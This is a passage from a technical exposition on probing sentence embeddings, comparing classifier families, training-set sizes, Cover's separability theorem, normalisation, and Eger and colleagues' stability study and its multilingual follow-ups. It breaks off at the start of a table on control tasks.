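Zheng and colleagues then trained both classifiers on features from seven image models, using two sets of labelled pictures with 10 and 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in all 14 combinations, but it was ahead at small training sizes and behind at large ones in only about half of them. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) repeats the usual conclusion that Naive Bayes should win only when samples are small. In the other half of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, it didn't win even then, because logistic regression was already above the low limit that Naive Bayes was quickly approaching. The curves crossed mostly with models trained on labelled or captioned images. These are all image features, so whether the curves cross for a given sentence encoder still has to be measured.

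### Random forests and properties spread over many dimensions

A decision tree can halve a training set of 2,000 sentences about 11 times before reaching single sentences, and a set of 10,000 about 13 times. Each prediction therefore depends on roughly a dozen of the embedding's 4,096 dimensions.

If swapping two words shifts each of 1,000 independent dimensions by a tenth of a standard deviation, a weighted sum of all of them allows 94% accuracy, but no classifier that uses only 11 of them can exceed 57%. A forest does better than a single tree because it combines the votes of trees that use different dimensions. Good splits are also hard to find within each tree. In a branch with 50 sentences of each class, the difference between the two class averages has a sampling error of 0.2 standard deviations, twice the real shift, so the choice of dimension is largely random.

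*A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2021) proves that when the target is a sum of separate contributions from $s$ dimensions, a single tree's squared error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as much data when 10 dimensions matter and 2,048 times as much when 20 do. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the way a tree predicts from the average of the examples in one final branch, ignoring information about the same dimensions from examples in other branches. The theorem covers only single trees that predict numbers, not classes. In their simulations, random forests improved markedly faster than single trees but much more slowly than the best possible method.

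A random forest can have the advantage when a few individual dimensions hold the property. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) reports that tree-based models beat neural networks on ordinary data tables, whose columns have meanings such as age or weight. The neural networks did better than the tree-based models after a random rotation, which replaces the columns with mixtures of columns but leaves the distances between rows unchanged. The paper cites a proof by Ng that, in the worst case, the number of examples needed by any learner unaffected by rotation grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features.

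Rotating the embeddings doesn't affect logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights, but it does affect Naive Bayes and random forests. A random forest might give very different scores to two encoders whose embeddings differ only by a rotation, because its score depends partly on whether an encoder stores a property along single dimensions.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

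Given enough dimensions, logistic regression can fit training labels that have nothing to do with the sentences. A theorem usually credited to Thomas Cover shows how many dimensions are enough. Take $m$ embeddings of $D$ dimensions and label each one by tossing a coin. There are $2^m$ possible labellings. If the embeddings are in general position, meaning that no $D+1$ of them lie on the same flat surface, then a flat boundary can separate the two classes perfectly for this share of the labellings:

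$$F(m,D) = \frac{1}{2^{m-1}}\sum_{i=0}^{D}\binom{m-1}{i}$$

This is the probability of getting at most $D$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. It equals 1 up to $m = D+1$ and one half at $m = 2(D+1)$. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) therefore put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per adjustable weight, counting the intercept as a weight.

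The proof that Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, presents adds one point at a time. Consider a labelling of the existing points that some flat boundary can separate. If such a boundary can also pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two separable labellings. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable weight. So if $C(m,N)$ is the number of separable labellings of $m$ points with $N$ adjustable weights,

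$$C(m+1,N) = C(m,N) + C(m,N-1)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly, with $N = D+1$, leads to the sum above.

The table applies the formula to five encoders from Eger and colleagues' 2020 experiments. LASER was trained on translations between many languages, QuickThought on recognising neighbouring sentences, and InferSent on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Labels at which half of all labellings are separable | Share separable at 2,000 labels | Share separable at 10,000 labels |
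|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 602 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| BERT | 768 | 1,538 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| LASER | 1,024 | 2,050 | 87% | Almost 0% |
| QuickThought | 2,400 | 4,802 | 100% | Almost 0% |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 8,194 | 100% | Almost 0% |

As labels are added, the probe goes abruptly from fitting nearly every possible labeling to fitting almost none. At 4,096 dimensions, the share it can fit falls from 98.5% at 8,000 labels to 1.2% at 8,400. An experimenter who trains the same probe on 2,000 labels for all five encoders is therefore comparing probes under very different conditions, since the probe can fit any labels on InferSent embeddings but has to find a pattern in averaged word vectors.

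### Fitting the training set and predicting new sentences

With 2,000 coin-toss labels, a probe on InferSent embeddings could fit its training set perfectly and still score only about 50% on new sentences.

Cover called a new point ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training set put it in one class and some put it in the other. With 2,000 labels and 4,096 dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Cover's formula also gives the chance of ambiguity when all separable labellings are equally likely, which at 10,000 labels is about 69% for 4,096 dimensions and 3% for 300.

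These figures are pessimistic for real probing tasks. Cover deliberately left out that examples in the same class tend to cluster and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both help a probe classify new sentences correctly even when many boundaries fit the training labels.

Regularisation makes use of that structure. For labels $y_i$ of +1 or −1, logistic regression with the usual penalty minimises

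$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first part of the training objective rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalises large weights. The penalty favours boundaries that leave a wide gap on both sides over others that fit the training set equally well. Arbitrary labels usually take larger weights to fit than labels that follow a clear pattern in the embeddings, so the penalty discourages memorising arbitrary labels more than learning such a pattern.

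With a penalty, the number of dimensions is no longer a good measure of what the probe can fit. If the weight vector has length at most $W$ and every embedding has length at most $R$, the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions, which measures how well they can fit noise, is at most $WR/\sqrt{m}$. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this bound, although embeddings with more dimensions often have a larger $R$. This helps explain how logistic regression can learn from fewer labels than it has weights. But a penalty that is too strong lowers the score the probe can reach with many labels. The best strength therefore changes with training size, and choosing it at one size and reusing it at others may distort the scores there.

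### Larger embeddings tend to score higher

With plenty of labels, extra dimensions usually help a linear probe. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) trained word vectors of increasing size, averaged them into sentence embeddings and tested these with logistic regression on six practical tasks, such as sentiment analysis. Scores rose with size, but with diminishing gains. Two purpose-built sentence encoders, with 512 and 700 dimensions, had little or no advantage over averaged word vectors of the same size. InferSent's developers also saw their model improve with size, and suggested that classes are more likely to be linearly separable in a longer embedding.

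Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, enlarged embeddings without training an encoder. One of their methods multiplies each word vector of 300 numbers by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers, then combines the resulting vectors into a sentence embedding. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of this method, a plain average of the original word vectors, and InferSent on six of the SentEval probing tasks.

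| Task | Plain average (300 dimensions) | Random projection (4,096) | InferSent (4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 60.5 | 64.4 | 80.6 |
| Word content | 87.5 | 97.1 | 93.5 |
| Top constituents | 62.7 | 71.3 | 78.2 |
| Bigram shift | 50.0 | 49.8 | 57.3 |
| Tense | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.8 |
| Subject number | 78.0 | 81.5 | 84.8 |

On tense, InferSent leads the plain average by 3.1 points but the random projection by only 0.5. On word content, it leads the plain average by 6.0 points but trails the random projection by 3.6. A researcher who used only the plain average, the shorter baseline, would credit InferSent's training with gains that a random projection nearly matches or exceeds. Longer embeddings don't help on bigram shift, because both untrained methods discard word order.

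Adding numbers to an embedding helps only if they let the probe compute something new. If the final step is a plain average, the 4,096 numbers are just weighted sums of the original 300, and a linear probe can't draw any new boundaries. The embeddings also stay on a 300-dimensional surface, so they are not in general position and Cover's count for 4,096 dimensions doesn't apply. Taking the maximum over the words in each dimension avoids this, because a maximum is not a weighted sum. Wieting and Kiela also used a random matrix to expand finished embeddings from trained encoders to 24,576 dimensions. This seemed to hurt accuracy, which fell from 79.4% to 75.2% on film-review sentiment for the SkipThought encoder.

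Among random encoders built directly at sizes from 512 to 24,576 dimensions, larger ones did better in most cases, though the largest seemed to overfit on a few tasks. These results used each task's full training set. With a few hundred labels, overfitting would probably begin at a smaller size, so the advantage of a long embedding could shrink or reverse.

### Normalisation can change the ranking

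Encoders also differ in the scale of their values, which affects regularised probes. A dimension that ranges between −0.01 and 0.01 needs a large weight to influence the prediction, and the penalty discourages large weights. The same information on a larger scale needs a smaller weight, so it is penalised less. A common remedy is to subtract each dimension's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This step has almost no effect on Gaussian Naive Bayes or random forests, because their means, variances and thresholds rescale with the dimension.

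Eger and colleagues (2019) tested normalisation on nine encoders with logistic regression. Most encoders gained on average, and normalisation changed the order of three of them (the 800-dimensional averaged word vectors and the two purpose-built encoders). The effect was larger when they compared sentences by the angle between their embeddings, with no trained classifier to compensate for scale. The correlation with human similarity judgements rose from 0.41 to 0.62 for one set of averaged word vectors but stayed at 0.70 for one of the purpose-built encoders.

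They recommend tuning normalisation for each encoder and task, comparing embeddings of the same size, and reporting results for at least logistic regression and an MLP. The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation should come only from the training sentences, as they did in these experiments, so that no information leaks from the test set. Wieting and Kiela likewise advise using equal dimensions and the same classifier with the same settings. They suggest comparing an existing encoder with a random encoder of the same size, since researchers often can't change the existing encoder's size.

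## What happens when classifier and training size are varied together

Classifier families improve at different rates as training data grows, so the choice of classifier and the number of labeled examples may together determine which encoder scores highest. In their 2019 paper on evaluation pitfalls, Eger and colleagues said it was an open question whether encoder rankings stay the same across classifiers. They knew of only one relevant comparison, in which replacing logistic regression with an MLP raised one encoder's score by 3.4 points and InferSent's by 2.2.

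In 2020, Eger and colleagues tested every combination of four classifier families and six training sizes. They wanted a probing setup for languages with few labelled sentences. Researchers can't simply copy the English setup for these languages, because it relies on parsers to produce many of its labels. Such parsers existed for only about 100 languages at the time, and some were considerably less accurate than the English ones.

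### Seven encoders, nine tasks and 24 combinations

The study compared seven sentence encoders: averaged word vectors; the average, minimum and maximum of the word vectors joined together (900 dimensions); an untrained recurrent network (4,096 dimensions); InferSent; QuickThought; LASER; and BERT, with its last-layer token vectors averaged into one.

Six of the nine English tasks come from SentEval: bigram shift, tree depth, sentence length, subject number, word content and top constituents. Eger and colleagues added three. In the voice task, the probe has to detect a passive construction. In subject–verb agreement, it has to detect errors such as "They works together", which the researchers produced by changing the verb form in half the sentences. In subject–verb distance, it has to predict which of five ranges the distance between subject and verb falls into.

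They trained logistic regression (LR), an MLP, Naive Bayes (NB) and a random forest (RF) on training sets of 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 100,000 sentences, keeping the class proportions of the full set. They tested every probe on 10,000 sentences. Testing all 24 combinations of classifier and size on seven encoders and nine tasks gave 1,512 scores.

Some classifier families were tuned more than others. The MLP had 18 possible settings, combining three hidden-layer sizes, dropout of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and a penalty on squared weights of $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-1}$. The random forest had four maximum tree depths (10, 50, 100 or unlimited). Logistic regression had the same two penalties as the MLP. These penalties differ by a factor of 10,000, and the best strength depends on training size, so neither may have suited logistic regression well at some sizes.

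The paper says only that its Naive Bayes implementation came from the Python library scikit-learn, which offers five variants. Three of them are meant for counts or categories, not the continuous values in embeddings. The Gaussian variant is the natural choice, but the Bernoulli variant would also run. By default, it records only whether each number is above zero, which discards much of the information in an embedding. Part of Naive Bayes's poor results could therefore be due to the choice of variant, which the paper does not report.

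### How the study measures agreement

With no ground truth to check against, Eger and colleagues looked for a setup whose results most other setups share. They compare this to agreement between human annotators. For classifier $c$, task $i$ and training size $s$, let $\mathbf{c}_i(s)$ be the list of the seven encoders' scores. The similarity of two training sizes $s$ and $t$ is the correlation between their lists, averaged over the $n = 9$ tasks:

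$$\mathrm{sim}_c(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho^{*}\big(\mathbf{c}_i(s),\,\mathbf{c}_i(t)\big)$$

The star means that any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 counts as zero. Eger and colleagues computed everything with both Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves, and Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the encoders. To compare two families, they replaced the second list with the scores from another classifier $d$.

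The stability of a training size is its average similarity to all $N = 6$ sizes:

$$\mathrm{sim}_c(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\mathrm{sim}_c(s,t)$$

The following invented example has one task, four encoders (A to D) and three training sizes, and it ignores the cut-off. For four encoders, the Spearman correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/10$, where $d$ is the difference between an encoder's two ranks.

| Labels | Ranking, best first | Correlation with 2,000 | With 10,000 | With 100,000 | Stability |
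|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | A, B, C, D | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | A, C, B, D | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | C, A, D, B | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.53 |

The most stable size is 10,000 labels, because its ranking is partway between the other two. It would still be the most stable by this measure even if the ranking at 100,000 labels were correct.

### Agreement across sizes and families

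The next table shows how well each family agreed with itself when only the training size changed.

| Classifier | Average Pearson | Lowest Pearson | Average Spearman | Lowest Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF | .853 | .623 | .800 | .529 |
| MLP | .843 | .420 | .810 | .480 |
| LR | .805 | .502 | .808 | .524 |
| NB | .671 | .292 | .626 | .174 |

The random forest, the MLP and logistic regression are close together, and practically tied by Spearman correlation. The lowest values are more worrying, because even for logistic regression, two training sizes give results that correlate at only about .5 with the same encoders, tasks and classifier.

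Changing the family usually made a bigger difference.

| Pair | Average Pearson | Lowest Pearson | Average Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR and MLP | .790 | .481 | .777 |
| LR and RF | .640 | .406 | .602 |
| MLP and RF | .632 | .492 | .564 |
| RF and NB | .320 | .029 | .287 |
| MLP and NB | .236 | −.043 | .205 |
| LR and NB | .197 | −.057 | .147 |

Replacing logistic regression with an MLP changed the results only slightly more than changing the number of labels for logistic regression did (.790 against .805). The choice of tasks may partly explain this, because Eger and colleagues left out coordination inversion and semantic odd man out, two of the three tasks on which the MLP had clearly outperformed logistic regression for Conneau and colleagues' translation encoder.

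Naive Bayes agreed poorly with all the other classifiers. The authors judged its agreement with logistic regression acceptable only with 100,000 labels, while the random forest's was acceptable with 10,000.

### The most stable combination

Eger and colleagues then scored each of the 24 combinations. For every task, they went through all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven encoders and found the one with the highest average Spearman correlation with the 24 observed rankings. Barring ties, this is the order one gets by sorting the encoders by average rank. Call it $r_{\max}$. A combination's score is the sum, over the nine tasks, of the correlation between its own ranking and $r_{\max}$:

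$$\mu_{(c,s)} = \sum_{i=1}^{9}\rho^{*}\big(r^{(i)}_{(c,s)},\,r^{(i)}_{\max}\big)$$

Correlations below 0.75 count as zero here, so the score runs from 0 to 9.

| Classifier | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LR | 10,000 | 7.6 |
| LR | 20,000 | 7.3 |
| RF | 100,000 | 7.2 |
| MLP | 20,000 | 7.0 |
| MLP | 30,000 | 7.0 |
| MLP | 10,000 | 6.9 |

On this basis, Eger and colleagues recommended logistic regression with 10,000 labels and said that SentEval's standard 100,000 appeared less stable. They also noted that the top scores are close together.

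The combinations ranked first to sixth are closer than their totals suggest, because of the 0.75 threshold. With seven encoders, Spearman correlation moves in small steps, and the step below .750 is .714. If two neighbouring encoders trade places on one task, a combination's correlation on that task can drop from .750 to .714, which takes 0.75 off its total. That is more than the 0.7 between first and sixth place. Two encoders whose accuracies differ by half a point could easily trade places by chance, and the paper reports no repeated draws of the smaller training sets that would show how often this happens.

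### Why the middle sizes come out most stable

For all four classifiers, 10,000 and 20,000 labels were the most stable sizes, and 2,000 and 100,000 the least. This pattern would appear if the ranking of encoders changed gradually as labels were added, so that two sizes agreed less the further apart they were. It therefore doesn't establish that 2,000 labels are too few or 100,000 too many. The table gives the typical factor (the geometric mean) by which each size differs from the other five.

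| Labels | Typical factor |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.9 |
| 5,000 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 |
| 20,000 | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 4.2 |
| 100,000 | 11.1 |

The two sizes nearest to the rest are 10,000 and 20,000, and the two furthest are 2,000 and 100,000. This doesn't depend on measuring distance as a ratio, because the third and fourth of any six points on a line have the smallest total distance to the others. If the grid had been 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000, steady drift would have made 30,000 and 100,000 the most stable sizes, even with the same probes.

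Each size's stability also includes its correlation with itself, which is always 1. This adds the same amount to every size, so it doesn't affect their order, but it makes the agreement look better. A stability of .80 means an average correlation of .76 with the other five sizes. The paper doesn't specify whether the averages across sizes in the earlier table also include these self-correlations. If they do, the .805 for logistic regression corresponds to an average correlation of .766 between different sizes.

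There are independent reasons to distrust results from 2,000 labels. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe can fit any labelling of that many InferSent embeddings but not of that many averaged word vectors, so the comparison between encoders is unfair. No comparable argument applies to 100,000 labels. Some of the study's own results also favour large training sets, since the rankings from the random forest and Naive Bayes both agreed more with the ranking from logistic regression as labels were added. These classifiers make different kinds of mistakes, so a ranking they agree on is more likely to come from the embeddings than a ranking shared by neighbouring training-set sizes of one classifier.

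### Which classifiers form the majority

Every combination counts equally towards $r_{\max}$, and half of the 24 combinations use logistic regression or an MLP. These two classifier families produce largely similar rankings, so they bring $r_{\max}$ closer to their own rankings and then score well for being close to it. Each combination is also scored against a ranking that includes its own results.

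The published averages give a rough check of how much this matters. The middle column shows each family's average Pearson correlation with all four families, including itself at different training-set sizes. The right-hand column shows the same average for a study without the MLP.

| Classifier | With all four families | Without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | .625 | – |
| RF | .611 | .604 |
| LR | .608 | .547 |
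| NB | .356 | .396 |

With all four families, the MLP, the random forest and logistic regression are practically level. Without the MLP, the random forest would lead. This calculation averages over training sizes, so it can't reproduce the ranking of individual combinations of classifier and training size, but it suggests that logistic regression ranks as stable partly because the comparison includes a similar classifier. Someone who had included two kinds of tree-based model and no MLP might have recommended a random forest.

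Few people would accept that as a reason to probe with random forests, whose scores can change when the embeddings are rotated. The better arguments for logistic regression, which don't depend on the grid, are that it trains reliably and that its score clearly measures what a linear classifier can extract from the embeddings.

### Seven encoders and a cut-off

When the correlation between two lists of seven numbers lies between about −.55 and .55, its p-value is above 0.2 and the cut-off sets it to zero. Two setups that correlate at .50 on all nine tasks therefore get a similarity of 0, while two that correlate at .60 get .60. An average of .20 could come from two correlations of .90 and seven moderate ones that were set to zero. Naive Bayes may agree with logistic regression better than its average of .197 suggests, because that average mostly shows that clear agreement was rare.

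The cut-off also accepts some chance correlations, since two unrelated lists of seven scores will correlate at .55 or more about one time in ten. Eger and colleagues chose the high p-value because the lists are so short, and they call the small number of encoders a clear limitation.

Pearson correlation is also sensitive to outliers, as Eger and colleagues had themselves pointed out in 2019. Suppose one encoder scores 50% in two setups, and the other six score 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75% in the first setup but in reverse order in the second. The Pearson correlation is .92 because one encoder is far behind in both setups, while the Spearman correlation is −.25. A weak baseline such as averaged word vectors, which scores 50% on bigram shift, could have this effect. The Spearman averages in the study are only slightly lower than the Pearson ones, so outliers probably didn't create the main pattern.

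The choice of encoders affects even the Spearman correlation. A one-point shift in accuracy rarely changes the order of seven encoders spread over 20 points, but it often does when all seven are within two points of each other. Eger and colleagues deliberately combined strong encoders with weak baselines, and they warn that their results may depend heavily on this selection. Setups will probably agree less than they did in the study when researchers compare several similar language models.

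### Two examples per word

The study treats 2,000 labels as the same amount of data for every task, but that gives 1,000 examples per class for bigram shift and only two for word content, which has 1,000 classes. Even 10,000 labels provide only ten examples per word. With two examples per class, a probe may score so low with every encoder that the ranking is mostly noise. Such a task would lower the stability of the smallest size but provide no evidence about the two-class tasks.

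Readers can't check whether this happened, because the paper reports correlations rather than the accuracies at each size. The accuracies would also show whether encoders that switched ranks differed by ten points or by a tenth of a point, and whether scores were still rising at 100,000 labels. When Eger and colleagues later used smaller datasets in other languages, they reduced the word content task to 30 words, which leaves over 300 examples per word in a set of 10,000.

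### Unbalanced classes

Eger and colleagues also tested the effect of making one class more common than the other. For the four two-class tasks (bigram shift, subject number, subject–verb agreement and voice), they trained logistic regression on 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 sentences with class ratios of 1:5 and 1:10, then correlated the encoders' scores with those from balanced sets.

The correlation was typically between .6 and .8 on bigram shift and subject–verb agreement, and typically zero on subject number and voice. Changing the class ratio from 1:5 to 1:10 lowered it slightly further. The authors say class balance seems less critical than classifier and size, and they left it out of the main grid partly to save computation. But a correlation of zero on two of the four tasks is worse than the average agreement between logistic regression and a random forest, which supports treating class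 balance as a separate design choice.

### Turkish, Russian and Georgian

Eger and colleagues settled on logistic regression and about 10,000 labels, then probed encoders for Turkish, Russian and Georgian. They took the Turkish and Russian labels from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, collections of grammatically annotated sentences, and the Georgian labels from the Georgian National Corpus. Seven of the nine tasks were available for Turkish and Russian, and five for Georgian.

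The researchers first checked, for each encoder, whether it did well on the same tasks in English as in another language. The correlations with English were mostly zero or weakly positive. They then checked, for each task, whether the same encoders did well in both languages. Many correlations with English were again zero, and on subject–verb agreement, Turkish correlated negatively with English. Only bigram shift gave positive correlations for every pair of languages. Turkish, Russian and Georgian agreed more with one another than with English, which the researchers find plausible because English has little inflection and a fixed word order.

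The correlation between probing scores and results on practical tasks varied as well. Eger and colleagues compared probing scores with results on argument mining, sentiment analysis and question classification. Word content scores correlated positively with sentiment scores in every language except Georgian. Subject–verb agreement, which SentEval doesn't include, was the best predictor overall, with positive correlations in seven of twelve cases.

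Differences between the languages themselves are only one possible explanation for the mismatch with English. Some of the datasets were small or unbalanced:

| Dataset | Sentences | Class ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish, subject number | 4,093 | 5:1 |
| Turkish, voice | 8,417 | 6:1 |
| Turkish, subject–verb distance | 1,642 | 1.9:1 |
| Russian, subject–verb distance | 8,231 | 1.1:1 |

In English, unbalanced classes removed any clear correlation on two tasks, subject number and voice, at about the same class ratio as in the Turkish data. Two English datasets that differed only in balance would therefore probably have given different results too. The Turkish distance task has only 1,642 sentences, which is below both the smallest size in the English grid and the recommended size.

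The encoders also differed between languages. Eger and colleagues trained a separate InferSent for each language on machine-translated sentences, and they caution that the translations into Georgian may be poor, so a low InferSent score in Georgian could be due to the training data. They also mention an earlier comparison of English and Polish, by Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, which found that results in the two languages mostly agreed. That study drew both datasets from a parallel corpus and used 75,000 training sentences for each language, so it avoided the differences in training-set size.

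In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) also criticise the Russian data, because Russian word order is flexible and swapping two neighbouring words often leaves an acceptable sentence. They quote a sentence from the 2020 data, about having to take care of one's education, that is labelled as having incorrect word order although it is fine in Russian. Labels like this lower the score any encoder can reach. But they can't be the main reason for the mismatch with English, since bigram shift was the one task on which results consistently agreed across languages.

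### A later comparison of Russian and English

Mikhailov and colleagues built new Russian tasks, each with balanced classes and 100,000 training sentences. For word order, they swapped words only where the result is ungrammatical, for example by moving a preposition behind its noun. They then probed five multilingual encoders, all newer than most of those in the 2020 study, in Russian and in English. The table uses their logistic regression results at each encoder's best layer. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the encoders, calculated from the published accuracies.

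| Task | Best encoder in Russian | Best encoder in English | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | M-BART | M-BART | 1.00 |
| Object number | XLM-R | M-BERT | .80 |
| Tree depth | XLM-R | LaBSE | .72 |
| Word order | XLM-R | XLM-R | .50 |
| Tense | LaBSE and XLM-R | M-BART | .16 |
| Sentence length | M-BART | M-BART | .10 |
| Subject number | XLM-R | LaBSE | −.80 |

Even with equally large, balanced training sets and the same classifier, English rankings carried over to Russian on some tasks and not on others. This supports the 2020 conclusion that researchers shouldn't assume English results hold for other languages, this time without small and uneven datasets. The correlations are rough because they rest on five encoders, and on tense, four of the five English scores lie within 0.3 points of each other. The reversal on subject number may have more to do with label errors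 than with language. The English accuracies run from 85.6% to 90.7%, around the ceiling of 88.0% that Conneau and colleagues estimated from parser errors, so the English ranking could partly reflect which encoder best reproduces those errors.

### Stability is not correctness

Eger and colleagues write that their region of stability "may not be mistaken for a 'region of truth'", and that the results for other languages call the region itself into question. Both caveats matter for anyone using their 10,000-label recommendation.

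*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes a test's reliability from its validity. A test is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it should. Stability across classifiers and training sizes is a kind of reliability. Checking for it can expose a bad setup. If two setups rank the encoders in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong, unless the setups measure different quantities, such as linear and non-linear readability. But agreement doesn't establish validity, because the setups can have the same flaw.

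Different probes can easily make the same mistake when they all learn from the same sentences. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) trained several types of probe on language-model embeddings to predict how proficient the writer of a text was. The probes' average quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the true grades and penalizes large errors more than small ones, was 0.587 on texts from the same collections as the training data but 0.379 on texts from other collections. Their lead over a simple baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper explains that the probes tended to pick up features that merely accompany proficiency, such as topic. Varying the classifier or the number of labels within one collection might never reveal this problem, since every probe could rely on the same features.

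### Newer encoders

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the full grid with newer encoders, though it would not be hard to do. UKPLab, the research group behind the 2020 study, has released the trained QuickThought and InferSent models and the random network, so a new study could include the old encoders for comparison.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing this. They varied both the classifier (logistic regression or an MLP with 20 hidden units) and the training size (from 128 to 32,768 sentences per class, where the data allowed) on four SentEval tasks. Their encoders were multilingual BERT, SBERT (a version of BERT trained to place similar sentences near each other), InferSent and averaged word vectors. They wanted to estimate how many labels are needed to compare two setups, so they compared setups in pairs and didn't test whether a whole ranking of encoders stays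 the same when classifier and training size change.

*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (2024) varied training size for larger models, but with only one classifier family, penalised logistic regression. It compared embeddings from Llama 2, a generative language model, with those from two dedicated embedding models, bge-large and ada-002. Llama 2 did better on most of the text-classification datasets, and its lead was largest when there were few labels. So training size affected the gap between these encoders even where it didn't change their order. Adding task instructions to the text usually improved Llama 2's results but often worsened those of the embedding models. Anyone repeating the 2020 grid with current models would therefore also have to fix or vary the prompt.

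*Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of DNA sequence models, chooses between setups without relying on agreement. It tests six ways of combining many token vectors into one, each with two classifiers, logistic regression and an MLP. The researchers use the best result in the grid only to show how much the score can vary. They set aside 10% of the training data, select the setup with the highest average score on it over several random seeds, and use the test set once at the end. This procedure favours whichever classifier predicts best, regardless of a setup's position in the grid or its similarity to its neighbours. However, a strong classifier with plenty of labels can predict well partly because it has learned the task itself.

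## Checking whether the probe has learned the task by itself

A flexible probe trained on many labelled examples can score well even on an encoder that has learned nothing about language. Researchers can detect this by training the same probe on embeddings from an untrained encoder, or on made-up labels that it can learn only by memorising. The main studies of both checks probed vectors for single words, and the made-up labels need some redesign before they work for whole sentences.

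### An untrained encoder that scored 94%

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTM encoders (a kind of recurrent network) trained to predict the next word, translate, predict neighbouring sentences or reproduce their input. They also included an LSTM with random weights and random word vectors. Their probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, received the vector for one word in its sentence.

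One probing task was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The other was CCG supertagging, in which 1,327 finer tags describe how a word can combine with the words around it. Zhang and Bowman trained the probe on all the labelled sentences, on 10% of them, and on 1%. As a baseline, they gave each word the tag it had most often in the training set, without using an encoder. The table shows accuracy in percent at each encoder's best layer.

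| Task | Labels | Best trained encoder | Untrained encoder | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 79.5 | 81.8 |
| CCG supertags | All | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| CCG supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| CCG supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 62.0 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the labels, the untrained encoder is only about 3 points behind on part-of-speech tagging and 8 on supertagging. With 1% of the labels, it is 15 and 22 points behind, below every trained encoder and the baseline.

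The number of labels also changed which encoder scored higher. With all the labels, the first layer of one encoder trained to reproduce its input scored 93.1% on parts of speech, compared with 93.8% for the same layer of the untrained encoder. With 1% of the labels, the trained encoder scored 82.3% and the untrained one 74.5%. A researcher who used only the full training set would have concluded that this kind of training was useless for tagging. Conneau and colleagues found small gaps between trained and untrained sentence encoders, all with 100,000 labels, and those gaps might also widen with fewer labels.

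### Memorising words and their neighbours

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising. An untrained LSTM mixes the current word's vector with those of its neighbours, and the mixture still contains a lot of information about which words went in. With enough labels, a probe can learn to recognise the words and remember the tag for each combination, for instance that "run" is a noun after "a" and a verb after "they". This works even if the encoder doesn't represent parts of speech. The strategy fails with a small training set because it contains few of the combinations that appear in the test set.

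To test this explanation, they trained probes to predict, from the vector for one word, the word a fixed number of positions away. The candidates were about 1,000 words that each occurred between 100 and 1,000 times. Probes did better with the untrained encoder than with any trained one, so the best trained encoders' advantage in tagging can't come from holding more information about neighbouring words.

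This experiment shows that the untrained encoder keeps the information needed for memorising. It doesn't show that the tagging probe used that information, although the collapse with 1% of the labels is what we would expect if it had.

### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how well a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, drawn with roughly the same tag frequencies as the real data, and kept it for every occurrence, so "dog" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. No encoder can have learned these labels in advance, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that were absent from its training set.

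They also built a control task for dependency edge prediction, in which the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" depends on "dog". They randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last. They used rules because the answer is a position in the sentence, and a fixed random position for each word wouldn't work for sentences of different lengths.

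Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
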